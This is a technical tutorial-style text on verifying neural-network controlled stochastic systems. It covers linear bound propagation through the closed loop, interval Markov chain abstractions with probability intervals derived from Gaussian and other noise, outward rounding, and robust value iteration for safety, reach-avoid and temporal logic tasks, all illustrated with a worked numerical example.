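Jafarpour and colleagues describe it as well known that connecting a network verifier directly to a reachability tool can produce overly conservative results. Adams and colleagues avoid this by bounding the joined network. Li and colleagues avoid it by bounding the closed-loop map as one computation graph, in which each node is an elementary operation such as an addition or a ReLU. Their example of a learned plant has the form x + 0.1·NN(x), where NN is a network. The state x appears in both terms, so interval addition would lose the dependence between them even without a separate controller.

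### Nonlinear plants in the same graph

Backward substitution works for any operation that has linear lower and upper bounds, so the computation graph can include known physics as well as the network. Besides the usual activations, Li and colleagues list division, powers, exponentials, logarithms, square roots and trigonometric functions as supported operations. A vehicle model with terms such as speed times the cosine of the heading needs bounds only for the cosine and the product.

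Products have standard linear bounds, the McCormick envelopes. For x in [x₁, x₂] and u in [u₁, u₂],

xu ≥ u₁x + x₁u − x₁u₁ and xu ≥ u₂x + x₂u − x₂u₂

xu ≤ u₁x + x₂u − x₂u₁ and xu ≤ u₂x + x₁u − x₁u₂

Each of these bounds follows from multiplying two quantities of known sign. For instance, (x − x₁)(u − u₁) ≥ 0 rearranges to the first lower bound. Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, and likewise for the upper bounds, so an optimiser can tune the weights along with the ReLU slopes.

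Suppose the actuator in the example weakened towards the left end of the safe set, so that the mean of the next state became

m = x + (1 + 0.5x)u = x + u + 0.5xu

At x = −1 the control would have half its normal effect. On cell 2, the bound xu ≤ 0.2x − 0.2u + 0.04 gives

m ≤ 1.1x + 0.9u + 0.02

The coefficient of u is positive, so the next substitution uses the upper bound on u. With α = 1 that bound is −x, and

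m ≤ 0.2x + 0.02

which is at most −0.02 on the cell. For the lower end, xu ≥ 0.5x − 0.2u + 0.1 and u ≥ 0.05 − 0.75x lead to m ≥ 0.575x + 0.095, which is at least −0.25. The mean box [−0.25, −0.02] is again exact. Interval arithmetic gives [−0.55, 0.28], more than three times as wide.

For plants with more complicated formulas, a Taylor expansion can provide the bounds instead. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the plant's equations over a small region with a first-order expansion and a proven bound on the remainder. It then uses McCormick envelopes to multiply these bounds with linear bounds on the gradient of a network that certifies a safe region. The paper covers continuous-time systems without random noise. An abstraction needs bounds only on f, not on the gradient of a network.

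### How the error shrinks with the cell

The relaxation error goes to zero as cells shrink, at a rate that depends on its source.

For a ReLU that may be on or off, the upper line is at most (U − L)/4 too high, so the error falls in proportion to the width of the neuron's input interval. Smaller cells also leave fewer neurons in this state, which Li and colleagues give as one reason splitting works well for ReLU networks. In the example, even a much finer grid would have at most one cell with a kink inside it.

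The gap shrinks faster for smooth functions such as tanh and sine. It falls with the square of the interval's width, as does the remainder of a first-order Taylor expansion. The McCormick bounds on a product are off by at most a quarter of the product of the two widths, so halving both widths also cuts the maximum error by a factor of four.

The bounds from interval addition tighten slowly as cells shrink, in every cell where the control depends on the state. In cell 3 of the example, interval addition gives a mean box that extends one cell width on each side of the true value, 0. Shrinking this box to [−0.1, 0.1] would require cells of width 0.1, four times as many along the axis. In a system with three state variables, the same refinement along each axis would multiply the number of cells by 64. Bounding the composed map gives the exact value without refinement.

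If we halve cell 2, which contains a kink, the composed bounds with α = 0 become [−0.1, 0.1] on the left half and exactly 0 on the right half, where the neuron is always on. Interval addition gives wider bounds, [−0.2, 0.1] on the left half and [−0.2, 0.2] on the right.

### Keeping the controller's bounds symbolic

Some tools handle the network and the plant in separate modules, often because the plant follows a differential equation and needs its own solver. They can still preserve the dependence of the network's output on x if the network module passes on bounds that are linear functions of x instead of constants.

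Jafarpour and colleagues do this for controllers in continuous time. For a linear plant, the idea carries over directly to one discrete step. Let the mean be Px + Qu, and let CROWN bound the controller by Aₗx + bₗ ≤ u ≤ Aᵤx + bᵤ. Then

mean ≥ (P + Q⁺Aₗ + Q⁻Aᵤ)x + Q⁺bₗ + Q⁻bᵤ

The method merges the plant's matrix and the controller's slopes into one matrix before evaluating the bound over the cell. The minimum of a sum is never below the sum of the separate minima, so merging cannot make the bound worse. On cell 2, the merged slope is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and the lower bound is −0.1, whereas evaluating the two terms separately gives −0.6 + 0.2 = −0.4. Similarly, Jafarpour and colleagues prove that for linear plants in continuous time, the boxes from the merged matrix always lie inside those from the separate matrices.

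For nonlinear plants, they compare three ways of using the controller's bounds. The "global" version reduces the control to one interval for the whole box. The "hybrid" version runs CROWN once and evaluates the resulting linear functions separately on each face of the box. It can do this because, in continuous time, the motion of a face depends only on the states on that face. The "local" version runs CROWN again for every face. For ReLU networks, they prove that the local boxes lie inside the hybrid boxes, and the hybrid boxes inside the global ones.

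They tested all three on a vehicle with four state variables and a controller with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The hybrid and local boxes were close in size and much smaller than the global ones, but the hybrid version ran much faster than the local one. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping the linear functions rather than from rerunning CROWN. The evaluation on faces has no counterpart in a discrete-time abstraction, because every point of the cell jumps to its next state at once. Linear functions still have an advantage over intervals there.

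Shen and Chou carry the linear terms through the whole calculation. They represent a set of states as a Taylor model, a polynomial plus an interval that covers the error. In the linear case it has the form

c + Az + I

where z ranges over a box and I is the interval. To fit the output of a network into this form, they require CROWN's lower and upper functions to have the same slope. The network's output is then again a linear term plus an interval, and the plant's solver can continue from there. Earlier tools that combined Taylor models with CROWN typically converted the sets to plain intervals between the two modules.

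Requiring equal slopes removes some freedom. If both lines in the example have the chord's slope, 0.75, the composed bounds on cell 2 become [−0.1, 0.075] instead of [−0.1, 0]. If both have slope 1, the bounds are exact. As before, the right choice of slope depends on the loop and not on the neuron alone.

In their discrete-time test, Shen and Chou ran a randomly initialised network with three hidden layers of 96 neurons for ten steps from 128 random starting boxes. Their program was about 100 times faster than a version of CROWN that bounded all the steps jointly, and its sets were similar in volume but slightly looser. The speed advantage probably matters less for an abstraction, which needs bounds for only one step at a time because fresh noise enters at each step and the finite model is used to analyse behaviour over multiple steps.

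In a comparison on a continuous-time quadrotor, the library immrax, which uses plain intervals, ran slightly faster than Shen and Chou's program but produced much larger sets. In up to 95% of cases, their volume overflowed to infinity. Splitting each starting box into 64 pieces still left immrax's sets very loose. Errors compound over many steps in this test, so it exaggerates the difference to expect in a one-step abstraction.

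Shen and Chou also measured how much extra computation shrinks the computed set. On one problem, cutting the starting box into eight pieces reduced the set's volume from 91.9 to 27.6 and raised the running time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Twenty steps of gradient-based refinement reduced the volume further, to 18.2, but took 108 milliseconds.

Splitting achieved less on a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables. Without splits, the bounds on the position of the arm's tip after 100 steps were 0.84 by 1.23. With 512 pieces they were 0.74 by 0.90, while 100,000 simulated trajectories covered 0.48 by 0.63. The true widths lie between the simulated widths and the 512-piece bounds. Halving each of the 40 axes once would take 2⁴⁰ pieces, about a trillion, so 512 pieces can refine only a few axes.

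## From bounds on the mean to intervals of probability

For each pair of cells, the finite model needs the smallest and largest probabilities of jumping from the first to the second. This probability depends on the starting point x only through the mean f(x), so the search can run over the possible means instead of over x. This avoids optimising through the network once for every pair, and the function to optimise is the same short formula for every network.

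### The landing probability as a function of the mean

In the whitened coordinates, the probability of landing in a box with sides [aₗ, bₗ] from a mean m is the product given earlier:

g(m) = the product over l of [Φ(bₗ − mₗ) − Φ(aₗ − mₗ)]

Numerical libraries usually supply the error function, erf, rather than Φ. Since Φ(t) = ½[1 + erf(t/√2)], the same probability is

g(m) = 2⁻ⁿ × the product over l of [erf((mₗ − aₗ)/√2) − erf((mₗ − bₗ)/√2)]

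which is the form that Adams and colleagues use. In the example, whitening divides everything by 0.2, so cell 3 becomes [−1, 1] and a mean of −0.1 becomes −0.5. The probability of landing in cell 3 from that mean is

½[erf(0.5/√2) − erf(−1.5/√2)] = ½(0.3829 + 0.8664) = 0.6247

### Why the extremes are easy to find

As the mean moves across the target, each factor of g rises to a single peak and then falls. Each factor is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is concave, although the factor itself is not concave because it flattens out on both sides.

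To see this for one factor, write h(m) = Φ(b − m) − Φ(a − m) and let φ be the standard normal density. The slope of the logarithm of h is

h′(m)/h(m) = [φ(a − m) − φ(b − m)]/h(m)

The derivative of φ(t) is −tφ(t), so the numerator equals the integral of tφ(t) from a − m to b − m. Dividing by h(m) gives the average noise among the outcomes that land in the target. As m increases, the interval of noise values that lead to the target, from a − m to b − m, moves left, and the average falls. The slope of log h therefore decreases in m, so log h is concave. With several state variables, log g is a sum of such functions, one per axis, so it is also concave.

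Suppose now that the possible means form a convex polytope.

- For the maximum, a concave function has no local peak below its highest one, so an ordinary gradient method applied to the logarithm of g finds the true maximum.
- For the minimum, every point of the polytope is a weighted average of its vertices. A concave function at a weighted average is at least the weighted average of its values at the vertices, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them. A program only has to evaluate g at the vertices and keep the smallest value.

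Both rules also require a convex target. The union of cells 1 and 5 in the example is not convex, because the cells are far apart. The probability of landing in it is 0.683 when the mean is −0.8 or 0.8 but 0.0027 when the mean is 0, so checking only the ends of the interval [−0.8, 0.8] would miss the minimum.

### The hull and the mean box

Adams and colleagues apply these rules to two sets that contain every possible mean. The tighter set is the convex hull of the small boxes that the linear relaxation defines at the cell's 2ⁿ corners.

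The hull contains f(x) for every point x of the cell. Any such x is a weighted average of the corners, and because the lower and upper bounds are linear, their values at x are the same weighted averages of their values at the corners. In each coordinate, f(x) lies some fraction of the way from the lower bound to the upper. If we take the point at the same fractions in every corner box and average these points with the same weights, we get f(x), so f(x) is in the hull.

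Every vertex of the hull is a corner of one of the small boxes. There are 2ⁿ boxes with 2ⁿ corners each, so finding the minimum takes at most 4ⁿ evaluations of g, which is 16 for two state variables and 1,024 for five. A program doesn't need to identify the vertices, because the other corners also lie in the hull and including them can't lower the minimum. Finding the maximum requires a convex optimisation. If f is linear and the relaxation reproduces it exactly, the hull is the exact image of the cell and both ends of the interval are exact, as in the linear systems that Cauchi and colleagues studied.

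The largest model that Adams and colleagues built had about 15,000 cells, or 225 million pairs for each action. Solving an optimisation problem for each pair would take too long, so they also give a faster construction based on the mean box.

Inside an axis-aligned box, each coordinate of the mean can vary without affecting the others. The factors of g are never negative and each depends on one coordinate, so the maximum of the product is the product of the separate maxima, and likewise for the minimum. Each one-dimensional problem has an immediate solution. The slope of h has the same sign as φ(a − m) − φ(b − m), which is positive while m is closer to a than to b. So h rises until m reaches the centre of the target and then falls symmetrically. On each axis,

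- the upper end of the interval uses the point of the mean box nearest to the target's centre, which is the centre itself if the box's side contains it
- the lower end uses whichever end of the box's side is farther from the target's centre

The nearest coordinates form one point and the farthest form another, and evaluating g at these two points gives the interval without an optimiser. This interval can be wider than the one obtained from the hull, because the box also contains combinations of coordinates that the hull excludes.

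### Targets that share an optimum

Many targets share the same nearest and farthest points in the mean box. Along one axis, the box's lower end is the nearest point to every grid interval entirely below the box, and its upper end is the farthest. The reverse holds for intervals entirely above the box. Only intervals that overlap the box along that axis must be handled individually.

Adams and colleagues use this to sort the targets into groups, as the appendix to their preprint describes. On each axis they merge all the intervals below the box into one, merge all those above it into another, and keep the overlapping ones separate. All targets with the same position on every axis then share both points. With three state variables and 20 intervals per axis, there are 8,000 targets. If the mean box overlaps two intervals on each axis, there are four positions per axis and 4³ = 64 groups. (The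 algorithm in the preprint prints union signs in its tests for overlap, where it must mean intersections.)

Grouping avoids repeating the search for the two points, but the program must still evaluate g for every target in a group because the targets differ. These evaluations can also reuse work, since each factor depends on only one side of the target. Mathiesen and colleagues store the one-dimensional intervals and never multiply them into a full table.

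In their experiments, Adams and colleagues used the mean box for every upper end and most lower ends. For targets that overlap the bounds on the mean, they computed the lower end by evaluating g at the vertices of the hull. They report that this gave a good balance between precision and scalability, probably because the next state usually lands in or near these targets, so a loose lower end there lets the adversary move a lot of probability elsewhere. There are also few such targets, and their lower ends need only evaluations at known points. Building the abstractions still took about 1.5 of the two hours that their experiment with five state variables took.

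### The outside state

The rules above apply to the safe set S when it is a box in the grid's coordinates, but not directly to the region outside S, which is neither bounded nor convex. The method therefore treats S as one large target and, as in the soundness condition, subtracts the largest and smallest probabilities of landing in it from 1 to bound the probability of landing outside. The published version of the paper by Adams and colleagues has S in these formulas, which confirms the misprint in the preprint.

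Subtracting the sum of the lower ends for all the cells from 1 avoids this calculation and gives a valid upper end, but it can be far too high. For cell 1 of the example, it is 0.6247, while the direct calculation gives 0.0062. The lower ends for different cells occur at different means, so their sum is much smaller than the probability of staying in S from any single mean.

### The intervals of the example

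For cell 2, bounding the composed map gave a mean box of [−0.1, 0]. The box contains 0, the centre of cell 3, so the upper end for a jump to cell 3 is the probability from a mean of 0, which is 0.683. The point of the box farthest from that centre is −0.1, which gives the lower end computed earlier, 0.625. The probability of a jump from cell 2 to cell 3 therefore lies in [0.625, 0.683].

With the bounds that treat the controller separately, the mean box was [−0.4, 0.3]. The upper end of the probability interval stays the same because the box still contains 0. The point farthest from 0 is now −0.4, so the interval becomes [0.157, 0.683], which is nine times as wide as before.

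The mean box for cell 1 is [−0.5, −0.1], which leads to six intervals:

| Target | Centre | Mean at the lower end | Mean at the upper end | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.5 | [0.006, 0.302] |
| Cell 2 | −0.4 | −0.1 | −0.4 | [0.302, 0.683] |
| Cell 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.1 | [0.067, 0.625] |
| Cell 4 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.1 | [0.000, 0.067] |
| Cell 5 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.1 | [0.000, 0.000] |
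| Outside | 0 (centre of S) | −0.1 | −0.5 | [0.000, 0.006] |

Cell 2 is the only target whose centre lies in the mean box, so it is the only one with an extreme in the box's interior. Cells 4 and 5 lie entirely to the right of the box and form one group. The grouping procedure treats cell 3 separately because it overlaps the box, but its centre also lies to the right, so its interval comes from the same two means. The outside state reverses the pattern of these three cells, because its probability is highest at the mean farthest from the centre of S. The zeros are rounded. The largest probability of reaching cell 5 is 0.00023, and the smallest probability of leaving S is 3.4 × 10⁻⁶.

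These intervals are as tight as any interval can be, because the loop really attains each of the three means in the table: −0.5 from x = −1, −0.4 from x = −0.9 and −0.1 from x = −0.6. The rest of the chain is narrower:

| From | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | 0.0013 to 0.0062 | 0.1573 to 0.3023 | 0.6247 to 0.6827 | 0.0666 to 0.1573 | 0.0002 to 0.0013 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
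| Cells 3, 4 and 5 | 0.0013 | 0.1573 | 0.6827 | 0.1573 | 0.0013 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

From cells 3, 4 and 5, the mean is always exactly 0, so the lower and upper bounds of every interval are equal and these rows are the same as in an ordinary Markov chain.

### When the variance depends on the state

In some models, the strength of the noise varies across the state space. These models often come from Gaussian process regression, which learns dynamics from data and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Mathiesen and colleagues handle them by computing an interval for the variance as well as the mean, for each cell and axis.

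The mean is no harder to choose than before, because the nearest point gives the highest probability and the farthest point the lowest for any fixed variance. The standard deviation s takes more care. If the mean lies inside the target, more noise always lowers the probability of landing there. If the mean lies outside, a little noise rarely carries the state as far as the target and a lot of noise usually carries it past or away, so the probability first rises with s and then falls. With the target's edges at distances p and q from the mean, where 0 < p < q, the peak is at

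s² = (q² − p²)/(2 ln(q/p))

The lower end of the interval therefore occurs at the smallest or largest s, but the upper end may occur between them. As printed, the formula of Mathiesen and colleagues uses only the smallest and largest variance for both ends. Suppose the standard deviation in the example ranges from 0.2 to 1, the mean is −0.5, and the target is cell 3. The probability is 0.067 at s = 0.2 and 0.140 at s = 1, but it peaks at 0.194 at s = 0.486, so an upper end of 0.140 would be unsound. The formula can be corrected by also evaluating the probability at the peak when the nearest mean lies outside the target and the peak falls within the range of s.

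### Gaussian mixtures

A mixture describes noise that comes from one of several Gaussians, each with its own weight. Suppose a gust pushes the state in the example 0.4 to the left in one step out of ten, on top of the usual noise. The landing probability is then 0.9 times one hump plus 0.1 times another. A sum of log-concave functions need not be log-concave and can have several peaks, so neither the vertex rule nor the nearest-point rule applies to the sum.

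They still apply to each Gaussian separately. For a jump from cell 2 back to cell 2, the usual noise gives the interval [0.157, 0.302] and the gust gives [0.625, 0.683]. Weighting the endpoints of these intervals by 0.9 and 0.1 gives [0.204, 0.340]. The exact range is slightly narrower, [0.210, 0.335], because the mean that maximises the probability under one Gaussian minimises it under the other.

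The weights may also depend on the state, for example when gusts are more frequent in one area. Mathiesen and colleagues bound each weight over the cell with an interval and let the adversary choose any weights that lie within these intervals and sum to 1. They keep a separate set of transition intervals for each Gaussian, and the adversary chooses the weights by solving a small linear programme.

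### Noise with other distributions

The nearest-point rule doesn't depend on the Gaussian formula. *Specification-guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) requires only that the noise components be independent and that each have a symmetric density with a single peak. The probability of landing in a target is the area under the density over a window as wide as the target, and moving that window away from the peak never increases the area. Each transition interval then takes two integrals per dimension. The paper's plants are "mixed monotone", so evaluating one function at the cell's lowest and highest corners gives a box that contains all the possible means, without linear relaxation.

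*Safe Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Planning via Interval MDP Abstraction* (2022) relies on the same property of the noise for a partly unknown plant. Its controller aims for the centre of a chosen cell, and the mean box is that centre plus or minus a high-confidence bound on the learned model's error.

The shape of the noise can strongly affect tail probabilities. Laplace noise has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation. If it replaces the Gaussian noise in the example, the probability interval from cell 2 to cell 3 becomes [0.694, 0.757], and the largest probability of leaving S from cell 1 more than doubles, from 0.0062 to 0.0146.

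With an asymmetric density, the landing probability is no longer highest when the mean is at the centre. But if the density has a single peak, the probability still rises once and falls once as the mean moves, so its minimum over an interval is at one of the two ends and a one-dimensional search finds the maximum. The vertex rule in the hull construction requires the stronger condition of log-concavity. Laplace and uniform densities satisfy it. Student's t, a standard model for very heavy-tailed noise, does not, so an engineer with such noise should use the mean box.

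Gracia and Lahijanian (2025) allow noise of any known distribution to enter the dynamics in any way, not just by addition. They divide the space of noise values into pieces with known probabilities and compute the set of next states that each piece can produce from the cell. The lower end of an interval is the total probability of the pieces whose sets lie entirely in the target, and the upper end is the total probability of the pieces whose sets overlap it.

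This more general method gives wider intervals than necessary when the noise is additive. For the jump from cell 2 to cell 3, it gives at best [0.533, 0.775], compared with [0.625, 0.683] from the error function. Cutting the noise more finely doesn't remove this difference, because the test uses the worst value of the mean for each piece of noise separately, whereas in the loop the mean is fixed before the noise arrives.

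If the distribution is unknown, samples have to replace the integral. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023) counts how many noise samples miss the target and converts the count into an interval that contains the true probability with confidence at least 1 − β, whatever the distribution. The interval depends only on the count, the number of samples and β, so a program can tabulate every case in advance and handle models with hundreds of millions of transitions. The confidence applies to each transition separately. The simplest way to guarantee with 99% confidence that all of 10⁸ intervals hold together is to add up their separate chances of failure, which requires β = 10⁻¹⁰.

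### Rounding outward

The soundness proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round. Rounding an endpoint to the nearest representable number may move it inside the true interval. The table for cell 1 makes this effect visible because it rounds to only three decimals. From x = −1, the loop jumps to cell 3 with probability 0.0666, but the printed lower end is 0.067. It stays in cell 1 with probability 0.3023, but the printed upper end is 0.302. The intervals for cell 5 and the outside state are also too narrow, so a model with the printed numbers would exclude the loop's true behaviour at x = −1.

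A strict proof requires rounding lower ends down and upper ends up, so that each rounded interval contains the exact one. Rounded this way to three decimals, the six intervals are [0.006, 0.303], [0.302, 0.683], [0.066, 0.625], [0.000, 0.067], [0.000, 0.001] and [0.000, 0.007].

Rounding to nearest can even leave a state with no valid distribution. The two ends of each interval coincide for transitions from cells 3, 4 and 5, and the rounded probabilities are 0.001, 0.157, 0.683, 0.157, 0.001 and 0.000. These sum to 0.999, so no distribution fits. Outward rounding prevents this because it can only lower the sum of the lower ends and raise the sum of the upper ends.

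Double precision has about 16 significant digits, so errors of this kind are usually far too small to affect a result over ten or a hundred steps, except in the tails. Beyond about 8.4 standard deviations, erf evaluates to exactly 1, so the difference between two such values is exactly 0. Zero is a sound lower bound on the transition probability, but using it as the upper bound removes a transition that the loop can make.

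Over an infinite horizon, a missing transition can reverse the answer. If the standard deviation in the example were 0.05, the largest probability of jumping from any of cells 2 to 5 to either cell 1 or the outside state would be about 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴. The erf formula would round this to 0, and a model checker would report that a state starting in these cells stays safe forever with probability 1, when the true probability is 0. The complementary error function, 1 − erf, avoids these false zeros because libraries compute it separately and it stays accurate in the tails. A program can also guarantee the direction of rounding by using interval arithmetic or by widening each result by more than the library's proven maximum error.

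Rounding errors also affect the mean box, because PyTorch works in single precision by default, with about seven significant digits. In the example, an error of 10⁻⁷ in the mean can change a transition probability by up to 2 × 10⁻⁷, so a strict implementation also widens the mean box slightly.

Sampling causes larger errors than rounding. IMPaCT, a tool that Mathiesen and colleagues compared with their own, finds the ends of the intervals with a general nonlinear optimiser and estimates the probabilities by Monte Carlo integration. Its final bounds were generally tighter than those from the mean box, but its intervals have no strict guarantee because each end has a random error. The optimiser can also fail. On a Gaussian mixture it produced no model, and on a benchmark with polynomial dynamics the tool returned an invalid number for every state.

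## Model checking the interval chain

The finite model consists of one row of intervals per cell. Model checking turns these rows into lower and upper bounds on the probability of success from each cell. The standard algorithm, robust value iteration, runs the backward recursion for safety or reach-avoid on the finite model and solves a small optimisation problem for every cell at every step.

### What the adversary may do

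At each visit to cell qᵢ, the adversary picks a distribution γ from the ambiguity set Γᵢ. Lahijanian and colleagues allow this choice to depend on the whole path so far. An adversary that minimizes the probability of satisfying the specification gives the lower bound, and one that maximizes it gives the upper bound.

Fixing one unknown chain for the whole run restricts the adversary and can raise the worst-case probability of success. Suppose that from cell A the loop stays in A with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves to B or C, and the intervals allow any split between B and C. From B the loop reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.6 and otherwise fails. From C it always reaches the goal but needs two steps. If the loop is in A with three steps left, the adversary does the most harm by choosing B, because C would leave enough time to reach the goal. If the loop stays in A and has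 two steps left, the adversary switches to C, which can no longer reach the goal in time. The probability of success is then 0.3, whereas any fixed split gives at least 0.45.

In reach-avoid tasks without a deadline, an adversary gains no such advantage by changing its choices. In *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) use the fact that finite games of this kind have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. The worst adversary can therefore make the same choice at every visit to a state, which amounts to a single fixed chain.

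### Robust value iteration

Let lowₖ(qᵢ) be the lower bound on the probability of k further safe steps from cell qᵢ. It starts at 1 for every cell and at 0 for the outside state, and each step computes

lowₖ₊₁(qᵢ) = the minimum over γ in Γᵢ of Σⱼ γ(qⱼ) lowₖ(qⱼ)

The outside state keeps the value 0. The upper bound upₖ follows the same recursion with a maximum in place of the minimum.

For reach-avoid, both sequences start at 1 on goal cells and 0 everywhere else. Goal cells stay at 1, obstacle cells and the outside state stay at 0, and the recursion updates the remaining cells.

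A finite sum replaces the integral over next states in the loop's exact recursion. The minimum still ranges over infinitely many distributions, but sorting the successors is enough to find it.

### The sorting step

The method goes back to Givan, Leach and Dean's paper on bounded-parameter decision processes. For the lower bound it works as follows.

1. Sort the possible next states by their current value, worst first.
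2. Give each of them the lower end of its interval.
3. Subtract the total from 1 to find how much probability remains.
4. Go down the list from the worst state, raising each to its upper end, until nothing remains.

If o₁, o₂, … is the sorted list, there is a position r such that every state before oᵣ gets the upper end of its interval, every state after oᵣ gets the lower end, and oᵣ gets whatever probability makes the sum 1.

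No distribution in the set gives a lower average than the sorted assignment. Every other distribution leaves a worse state below its upper end and a better state above its lower end, so the adversary can move some probability from the better state to the worse one, which lowers the average or leaves it unchanged. The upper bound uses the same procedure with the best state first.

In the first step of the safety recursion every cell has the value 1, so only the outside state matters. From cell 1 its probability can be as high as 0.0062, and low₁ is 0.9938. For the second step, the lower ends in the row for cell 1 sum to 0.3753, which leaves 0.6247 to hand out:

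| Order | Next state | Value low₁ | Lower end | Upper end | Added | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside | 0 | 0.0000 | 0.0062 | 0.0062 | 0.0062 |
| 2 | Cell 1 | 0.9938 | 0.0062 | 0.3023 | 0.2961 | 0.3023 |
| 3 | Cell 2 | 0.999997 | 0.3023 | 0.6827 | 0.3223 | 0.6247 |
| 4 | Cell 3 | 0.9999994 | 0.0666 | 0.6247 | 0 | 0.0666 |
| 5 | Cell 4 | 0.9999994 | 0.0002 | 0.0666 | 0 | 0.0002 |
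| 6 | Cell 5 | 0.9999994 | 0.0000 | 0.0002 | 0 | 0.0000 |

The outside state and cell 1 reach their upper ends, and the probability runs out partway through cell 2. Cells 3 to 5 have equal values, so their order doesn't matter. The two-step lower bound is

0.3023 × 0.9938 + 0.6247 × 0.999997 + 0.0668 × 0.9999994 = 0.9919

The adversary's distribution here is exactly the one the loop has at x = −1. The true two-step probability from −1 is still higher, at 0.9937, because the finite model lets a state that lands anywhere in cell 1 behave as if it were back at −1. In other models, the adversary may also combine interval endpoints that do not occur together at any single point.

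Repeating the step gives the lower bounds for longer horizons:

| Safe steps | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cells 3, 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9938 | 0.999997 | 0.9999994 |
| 2 | 0.9919 | 0.99996 | 0.99999 |
| 5 | 0.9910 | 0.99988 | 0.99993 |
| 10 | 0.9909 | 0.99977 | 0.99983 |

The ten-step upper bound is above 0.99999 in every cell. The order of the states never changes in this table, so the adversary chooses the same distributions at every step. In general the order can change between steps, so Lahijanian and colleagues recompute the distributions at every iteration.

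In a two-step reach-avoid task with cell 3 as the goal, the one-step lower bounds are 0.0666 from cell 1, 0.6247 from cell 2 and 0.6827 from cells 4 and 5. Sorting the states by these bounds puts the outside state first again, then cells 1 and 2, and the goal last. This gives a two-step lower bound of 0.477 from cell 1. For the upper bound, the adversary assigns as much probability as it can to the goal first, up to 0.6247, which gives 0.881.

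### Cost

Mathiesen and colleagues give the computational complexity of value iteration on an ordinary IMDP with |S| states and |A| actions as O(|S|² |A| log |S|), where the logarithm comes from sorting. The values are the same whichever cell the chain starts from, so a program can sort all the states once per step and reuse the order for every row. The remaining work is proportional to the number of intervals, |S|² |A|, and Lahijanian and colleagues give the same count for the sorting step.

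Adams and colleagues built a model with 15,000 cells and three actions. Checking it requires reading up to 675 million intervals per step. Building the intervals usually takes longer than checking them. On a robot benchmark with 1,600 cells and 441 control inputs, Mathiesen and colleagues needed 19 minutes to build an ordinary IMDP and under seven seconds to run value iteration on it.

### Temporal logic and the product with an automaton

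Richer tasks require memory of earlier states. For example, if a robot has to visit regions D1 and D2 in either order while avoiding O, its current cell doesn't show which of the two it has already visited. Adams and colleagues write such tasks in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), whose formulas combine statements about regions with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until".

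Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton. This finite-state machine reads the labels of the visited cells one by one and accepts once the run satisfies the formula. The automaton for this task has five states: nothing visited, only D1 visited, only D2 visited, done and failed.

The model checker then works with pairs (q, z) of a cell and an automaton state. If the chain moves from q to q′, the automaton reads the label of q′ and moves from z to z′, so the pair moves to (q′, z′). This transition has the same probability interval as the one from q to q′, because the automaton adds no randomness. Gracia and Lahijanian define the product this way and reduce every LTLf task to reaching an accepting pair, so robust value iteration applies directly.

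The task with D1 and D2 triples the number of values to update, since the done and failed states need no updates. The intervals don't have to be computed or stored again.

Suppose the loop in the example starts in cell 3 and must visit cells 2 and 4 within two steps, in either order. The first step leads to each of these cells with probability 0.1573. From cell 4, the loop reaches cell 2 with probability 0.1573, and from cell 2, it reaches cell 4 with a probability between 0.0666 and 0.1573. The probability of visiting both cells is therefore at least 0.1573 × (0.0666 + 0.1573) = 0.0352 and at most 0.0495. Cell 2 has a different value in each automaton state, so the adversary may pick a different distribution there for each state.

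The same scheme can handle a deadline. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (Riccardi, Badings and colleagues, 2026) notes that a finite horizon is a special case of the product in which the automaton counts steps. The index k in robust value iteration serves as this counter.

Lahijanian and colleagues use another logic, probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), in which one probability condition can contain another. For example, a condition on the probability of reaching a goal can require the path to stay in regions from which the probability of hitting an obstacle is below 0.05. The checker solves the inner condition first. If a cell's bounds lie on both sides of 0.05, they don't settle whether the cell meets the inner condition. The checker then treats the cell as violating it, which keeps the guarantee for the outer condition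 valid.

### Tasks without a deadline

If the loop has no time limit for reaching the goal, the bounds are the limits of lowₖ and upₖ as k grows. The values do not always settle after finitely many iterations, although Lahijanian and colleagues state that they do. For example, a state that reaches the goal with probability 0.5 at each step and otherwise stays put has the value 1 − 0.5ᵏ after k steps, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A program therefore has to stop early, which affects the two bounds differently.

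- Stopping the lower sequence early is sound. Each lowₖ is a guaranteed probability of success within k steps, and allowing more time cannot reduce it.
- Stopping the upper sequence early is unsound. Each upₖ limits the probability of success only within k steps, and the probability without a deadline may be higher.

A small change between iterations does not show that the limit is near. If a state reaches the goal with probability 10⁻⁷ per step and otherwise stays put, a program that stops when values change by less than 10⁻⁶ will stop at once and report nearly 0, although the true probability of eventually reaching the goal is 1.

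Interval iteration solves this by computing a second sequence that approaches the same quantity from above. This sequence starts at 1 in every state except the failed ones. The true value lies between the two sequences, so the program can stop as soon as they are close enough.

Sometimes the values from above and below never get close. If the chain can circulate forever among some states, a starting value of 1 can persist there. In an example from Bahmani and colleagues, the value from above stays at 1 in every iteration while the value from below settles at 0.1.

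With Gaussian noise and a bounded safe set this cannot happen, because every cell has a positive probability of leaving the set at each step. In the example with cell 3 as the goal, every other cell reaches either the goal or the outside state in one step with probability at least 0.0666. The difference between the sequences is therefore multiplied by at most 0.9334 at each step and falls below 10⁻⁶ within about 200 steps. A loop that can stay far from both the goal and the boundary for a long time may need many more steps.

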